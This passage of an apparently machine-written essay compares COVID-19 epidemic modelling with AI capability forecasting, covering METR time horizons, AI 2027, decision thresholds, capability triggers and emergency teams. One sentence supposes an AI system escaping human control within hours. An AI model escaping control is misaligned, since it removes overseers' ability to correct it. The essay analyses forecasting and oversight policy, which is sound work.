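A single speed-up can also look like the start of continuous acceleration. METR's three doubling times, 196.5, 131 and 89 days, fit steady acceleration, but they also fit a jump to a new constant rate in 2024. *AI 2027* also treats the recent speed-up as weak evidence for its curve. Lifland expects substantial acceleration only once horizons reach weeks or months. That can be tested in principle, but results for tasks of minutes or hours can hardly count against it.

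### Forecasts against outcomes

The forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive cannot be scored until one does or the likely dates have passed. Forecasts of time horizons can be scored sooner, and the AI Futures Project gives this as one reason to publish a detailed model.

The first year allows a rough check. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 49 minutes a year later. The two *AI 2027* curves give 95 minutes with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and 115 minutes with accelerating growth, and both would be higher if they included AI's effect on research. METR's March 2026 analysis implies about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, so by that estimate the long-run trend was too low and both *AI 2027* curves were somewhat too high. But other reasonable ways of fitting METR's data can as much as double the estimate, to about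 140 minutes, which would make all three projections too low. Because of this uncertainty, and because METR changed its tasks during the year, this check doesn't show which curve is most accurate.

The March results can rule out more extreme curves. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, to show how much freedom forecasters have in choosing one. In two of them, including the accelerating *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's median inputs, the 80% horizon reaches a month and a half by mid-2026. From 70 minutes in March, that would have required almost eight doublings in about three months. titotal also included a curve that levels off at 10 hours, which the March results do not test.

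Other forecasters made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found that month-old forecasts for software engineering in 2026 were already much too conservative. When those forecasts were made, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. Within about a year, then, one group had to postpone its date for superhuman coders by more than two years, while the METR researcher found that progress had been faster than expected. Both can be right, because time horizons can grow quickly even if the rest of a forecast is wrong.

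METR's intervals allow a small test of coverage. Its January table lists old and new estimates for seven AI systems, and six of the new estimates lie within the old intervals. The exception is a version of GPT-4, whose estimated horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower limit of 4. This is a lenient test because many tasks appear in both suites. Missing measurements also make forecasts harder to test. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases entirely, whereas American states reported deaths every week whether or not the forecasts were good.

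It is also unclear which date to score. In the *AI 2027* story, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. With Lifland's inputs, the two methods gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his own overall median was 2030, because he thought factors missing from the models would mostly cause delays. Kokotajlo's was 2028. In November 2025 the project added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year, not its median. A reader who treats 2027 as the forecast will judge the authors too harshly if the predicted events don't happen that year. But they chose the title, and most readers will have remembered it better than the medians.

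### How independent the forecasts are

Combining COVID-19 forecasts helped when the models made different mistakes. The two *AI 2027* methods were poorly suited to combining because the second contains much of the first. It extends the same time-horizon trend from a later starting date, then adds estimates for further obstacles, such as working with large bodies of code. Its starting point comes from RE-Bench, which is also part of METR's suite. An error in the time horizons would therefore affect both methods.

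Forecasters who used the same method still disagreed. Lifland and Jurkovic had medians of 2027 or 2028, while FutureSearch's forecasters had a combined median of 2032. The project put all three distributions in one graph at the top of its forecast. This is better practice than the single consensus that SAGE gave ministers, because taking the middle of the three would have hidden the latest date. But all three put their estimates into the same equations, so the spread mainly reflects uncertainty about inputs and could easily be too narrow.

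METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another forecast, which predicts when AI will do nearly all AI research. A METR researcher built it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's later model. A simpler version can show which complications matter, but agreement between the two would be weak evidence that their shared assumptions are right.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides more independent evidence by estimating horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and other programming tests. These horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, so the rapid growth is not limited to METR's own suite. However, most of these tests have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. A commenter on titotal's critique argued that tasks such as graphic design or forecasting would give drastically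 different horizons, and that getting from a one-year horizon to automated AI research takes many further assumptions. Testing AI systems on the unclear, unfinished problems that researchers face at work would address that objection more directly than fitting another curve to the same scores.

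## Where the comparison between epidemics and AI holds

Anyone with the code can rerun an AI forecast or change its inputs, just as researchers did with the epidemic models. It is harder to say whether governments and companies should act on such a forecast the way governments acted on epidemic models in March 2020. People have argued about this since the first wave.

### Who has drawn the comparison

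Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, compared the pandemic with AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the world over years instead of days, which should give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered the same advantages and that most institutions wasted them. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. People who called for early action seemed to others to be panicking. Krakovna later saw some improvement, because governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus.

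Jan Kulveit paused his AI alignment research for a year to work on the pandemic, and he and Gavin Leech helped write the Brauner study. In *Hinges and crises* (2022), they limit the comparison to AI crises that meet four conditions: the crisis unfolds over weeks or years, governments have some role, the risk is at least partly visible, and the public is engaged in some way. They expect the lessons of COVID-19 to be little help if an AI system escapes control within hours.

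The comparison reached a much larger audience in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote that the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His essay received more than 80 million views, according to The Free Press' *Are we at an AI precipice*. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), his main evidence is that he can describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and return to a finished product. He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years.

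Shumer's critics attacked both his evidence and his analogy. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, agrees that the newest systems are better but notes that Shumer gives no data on their reliability. Shumer also cites METR's time horizons without mentioning that they require success in only half of attempts. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argues that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas markets, regulation, liability and organisational inertia all affect how AI spreads. This is a good objection to a forecast about lawyers' jobs, but it is weaker against risks that arise inside an AI company, where employees can start using a new system without waiting for an outside customer or regulator.

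In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan objects to the comparison because infections followed a logistic curve, which levels off. Coogan expects AI to change society through a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. But levelling off is reassuring only if the harm done by then is tolerable. An uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic would have levelled off after killing about half a million people in Britain. Epidemiologists could calculate that death toll in advance, but nobody has a similar equation for AI.

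Supporters of the analogy sometimes exaggerate how predictable the pandemic was. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* quotes Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that the pandemic's timing and scale had been "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends". The scale was fairly easy to calculate, but the timing was not, since British modellers used too long a doubling time until the week of the lockdown.

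### The similarities

Both problems involve fast growth, but the epidemic grew much faster. Infections in Britain doubled about every three days in early March 2020, while METR's estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons range from 89 to 196.5 days. Measured in doublings, a month's delay in AI policy is equivalent to a delay of between half a day and one day in March 2020, and a law that takes two years to pass is equivalent to a delay of 11 to 25 days. Governments can impose a lockdown much faster than they can usually write and enforce rules for an industry, so the slower growth of AI does not necessarily make it easier for them to act in time.

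Warning signs come late in both cases. Deaths lagged about three weeks behind infections, and a company can use a new AI system internally before outsiders test it. Epidemiologists could correct for their delay because they knew how long it was, but outsiders don't know how far a company's internal systems are ahead of its public ones.

In both fields, few people build the models, and they rely on some of the same data. The Imperial and LSHTM groups both used data from the early epidemic in Wuhan, and the best-known AI forecasts rely on METR's tasks. Early action is also costly in both fields, and it is likely to look like an overreaction if it succeeds.

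Forecasts can change behaviour in both cases, but not always in the same direction. An alarming epidemic projection makes people more careful, which reduces infections. An alarming AI forecast may instead speed up the change it predicts. Shumer advises his readers to pay for the best AI systems and experiment with them for an hour a day, so those who follow his advice help to bring about the change he warns of. A forecast of very capable AI may also lead investors and rival companies to speed up its development. Other readers may demand regulation, so the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

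### The differences

Epidemiologists understood the basic mechanism of COVID-19 before the first British death. They knew how to calculate a death toll from R0 and the IFR, although they did not know either value exactly. For AI, no accepted model connects a longer time horizon to a number of deaths. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project can estimate when an AI system will replace programmers, but they need a separate argument to show that such a system would harm anyone.

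Epidemic modellers also learned quickly when they were wrong. Kulveit and Leech think weak, slow feedback may be the main problem in work on existential risk. In the pandemic, they could see the effects of similar work within weeks or months. A person working on AI safety may never find out whether the work prevented a catastrophe, and praise from colleagues is weak evidence that it did.

The most serious limit to the comparison is that forecasters of AI catastrophe get less feedback on their errors. The British modellers used hospital data to correct their estimate of the epidemic's doubling time within days. A forecaster who misjudges the chance of an AI catastrophe has no series of past catastrophes to check the estimate against. Test scores and minor incidents provide feedback, but mostly about what AI systems can do. They would reveal an error about catastrophic risk only if small failures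 resembled large ones.

The organisations that supply the data also differ. Hospitals reported COVID-19 patients whether or not the numbers suited them. AI companies control access to their systems and much of the information about how the systems were trained, and they have a financial interest in how others interpret that information. A company may exaggerate its system's abilities to customers and play down the dangers to regulators, so outsiders cannot correct for its bias by adjusting every claim in one direction.

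### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a government can impose restrictions today or wait a week and learn whether a threat is real. Restrictions cause harm C. If the threat is real, waiting causes additional harm D, and the government must then impose the restrictions anyway. The regret of a choice is the total harm it leads to minus the total harm the best choice would have led to in the same circumstances.

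| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | C |
| Wait a week | D | 0 |

If the threat is real with probability p, the expected regret is (1 − p)·C for acting and p·D for waiting. Acting now is therefore better when

p > C / (C + D)

For an epidemic, D depends on how much infections grow while the government waits. Suppose that 10,000 people will die if the government acts now, the death toll grows in proportion to infections, and the restrictions do as much harm as 10,000 deaths. The last column of the table applies if the government can lift the restrictions after a false alarm and so avoid 90% of that harm.

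| Doubling time | Extra deaths from waiting a week | Act now if p is above | Act now if p is above (restrictions lifted early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 16,000 | 38% | 6% |
| 3 days | 40,000 | 20% | 2% |

The error about the doubling time roughly halves the probability needed to justify action, and being able to reverse the action reduces it by a factor of six or more. However, people do not always lift precautions when the evidence changes. In *How we failed* (2022), Kulveit and Leech write that their own community of effective altruists and rationalists was slow to return to fairly safe activities in 2021, even after vaccination. A government that expects to be equally slow should use a figure closer to the third column.

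The calculation also depends on what the government learns while it waits. If it learns nothing, it faces the same decision a week later with more people infected. Waiting made some sense in early 2020, when each week brought new data on deaths, but it makes less sense for AI if the expected data are more scores on tests that the best systems already pass.

In practice, C is often as uncertain as D. The first version of the Brauner study included a survey that asked people to compare restrictions, such as two weeks of closed bars with two months of compulsory masks. According to Kulveit and Leech, the researchers had trouble publishing this version and eventually removed the cost-benefit analysis. Governments that read the final paper could see how much each measure reduced transmission but not how much people disliked it. Similarly, forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability do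 not estimate how much medical research or income would be lost to a delay.

The table is also less reliable for AI. If D is human extinction, almost any suspicion is enough to justify action under the formula, even a badly founded one. The table's zero for acting against a real threat may also be wrong, because one company's pause could give the lead to a less careful rival. The formula is therefore clearest for small actions that are easy to reverse, such as testing systems more often or postponing a release by a month, and much less useful for deciding whether to ban a technology for decades.

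Much of Shumer's advice to individuals requires little sacrifice. He tells readers to learn to use AI, build up savings and be cautious about new debt, which is sensible even if he is probably wrong about the speed of change. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, also want people to adopt AI, and they propose a tax credit for training workers. They disagree with him mainly about fear, which they believe pushes legislators towards restrictions. They add that panicked reactions were not "properly calibrated" even for COVID-19. That is partly true, but there were errors in both directions. England locked down too late, according to the Inquiry, while some careful people kept their precautions for too long.

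### Triggers instead of dates

A government can reduce its dependence on forecasts by deciding in advance what evidence will make it act. Ferguson and colleagues argued that restrictions tied to hospital data were more robust than restrictions of fixed duration. Tying restrictions to hospital data avoids having to guess months ahead when the epidemic will be under control. It also adjusts for severity, because a more dangerous virus fills intensive care sooner and so triggers restrictions after fewer infections. Ferguson and colleagues based the trigger on intensive care data because hospitals were testing the sickest patients most completely.

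They still needed a model to set the levels, because total deaths depended heavily on the trigger for starting restrictions, and also on the level for ending them. With all four measures, an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 400 cases a week, ending restrictions at 75% of the trigger instead of 25% raised projected deaths over two years from 39,000 to 51,000.

Ferguson and colleagues advised acting before intensive care admissions exceeded 200 a week. That threshold seemed safe at the growth rate they assumed, but the epidemic was actually doubling every three days. At that rate, restrictions triggered at 200 admissions a week would have come too late, because admissions would have reached about 5,000 a week, enough to fill every intensive care bed in Britain, before the restrictions had any effect on hospitals.

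AI developers use similar triggers, called capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, for instance in hacking or in helping to make biological weapons, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a pause. A threshold based on ability can take effect before anyone is hurt, which is essential if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe. But developers have to guess which level is dangerous, and their tests must be hard enough to detect it. For example, METR's present tasks are too short to measure a time horizon of one month, so they couldn't show whether a model had reached a threshold set at that level.

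Many hospitals report intensive care cases and ministers decide how to respond, but an AI developer may itself set the threshold, run the test, interpret the result and decide whether to stop. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of some of its models, so a developer will sometimes stop even when doing so sets it back. That same year, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A voluntary trigger for pausing therefore works only while the company is willing to keep it, and companies are likely to be least willing when rivals are close behind and they have the most to lose by stopping.

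Governments also break their own rules. Krakovna notes that the UK delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", although officials knew that early lockdowns worked better. But voters can remove ministers, which is one of Birch's reasons for leaving policy choices to ministers instead of scientists. Company managers don't answer to voters in this way, and they also profit from continuing.

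A developer's threshold would be more credible if an outside organisation ran the tests and the developer could waive the result only if someone with no financial interest in it publicly agreed. The threshold also needs a condition for ending a pause, because without one the developer can declare that it has done enough and resume whenever it likes.

### Hubs, open code and reserve teams

The simplest institutional proposal is to start monitoring earlier. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* argues that governments hesitated in 2020 partly because they did not recognise that the virus had already crossed a threshold, and it recommends investing early in monitoring and stress tests for AI. This is good advice under nearly any forecast, because monitoring costs little and makes later decisions easier.

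A shared forecast hub for AI could borrow much of its design from epidemiology. Kerr and colleagues explain that a hub's administrators must specify what teams will predict and how far ahead, and supply the observed values if they want to score the forecasts. Suitable targets for AI might include the longest time horizon METR measures in the next quarter or the number of serious incidents that companies report. Dated forecasts in one format would make it harder for forecasters to forget their failed predictions or for critics to misquote what they predicted.

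Scoring would be slow, however. The US COVID-19 hub collected outcomes from 50 states every week, while an AI hub with one quarterly target would get four outcomes a year. Suppose a team's 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, and its errors are independent. There is still a 41% chance that every outcome in the first year falls inside its intervals, and a 7% chance that every outcome does over three years. More targets would help, but many of them would depend on the same few AI systems, so a single surprise could make most of the forecasts wrong at once. A hub also could not score the probability of catastrophe, and good forecasts of test results would make a team only slightly more credible on that subject.

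Publishing a model's code is easier to recommend. Outsiders found a bug in the AI 2027 program within months because the forecasters had published the code, whereas Imperial's critics had to wait for a reworked version of CovidSim. A short program takes little work to publish, but publishing it does not reveal the data that companies keep private.

*Case for emergency response teams* (2022), by Kulveit and Leech, proposes a reserve of 30 to 50 people skilled in fields such as machine learning, biology, statistics and policy. Each would have to be more than 90% likely to be available at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would hold money and legal registrations in several countries, run exercises of 7 to 14 days each year, and employ someone to watch for emergencies. The proposal is unclear about when the team should start work, calling for a "relatively low" risk threshold in one place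 but saying that "the bar should be high" in another.

The best argument for such a team comes from *How we failed*. In June 2020, its authors wanted to forecast the second wave and had found a large funder. According to the paper, the University of Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let them hire skilled forecasters in time, and the funder could not quickly give it to a charity it had not vetted. An organisation with its own money would have avoided both problems. Kulveit and Leech believe the model could have warned of new waves about three months ahead. They acknowledge their conflict of interest, and the claim is optimistic given how poorly the American scenario hub later anticipated increases.

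A reserve team could also miss something important, as British modellers from influenza research did when they overlooked care homes. Kulveit and Leech write that their COVID-19 project worked only because its core members already knew each other from two earlier groups. Such ties help a team start quickly, but people from the same circle tend to share assumptions. For AI, the problem would be worse if most of the reservists had worked for the companies whose systems they were assessing. At least one team should therefore come from outside the others' circle and make its own estimate before it sees theirs.
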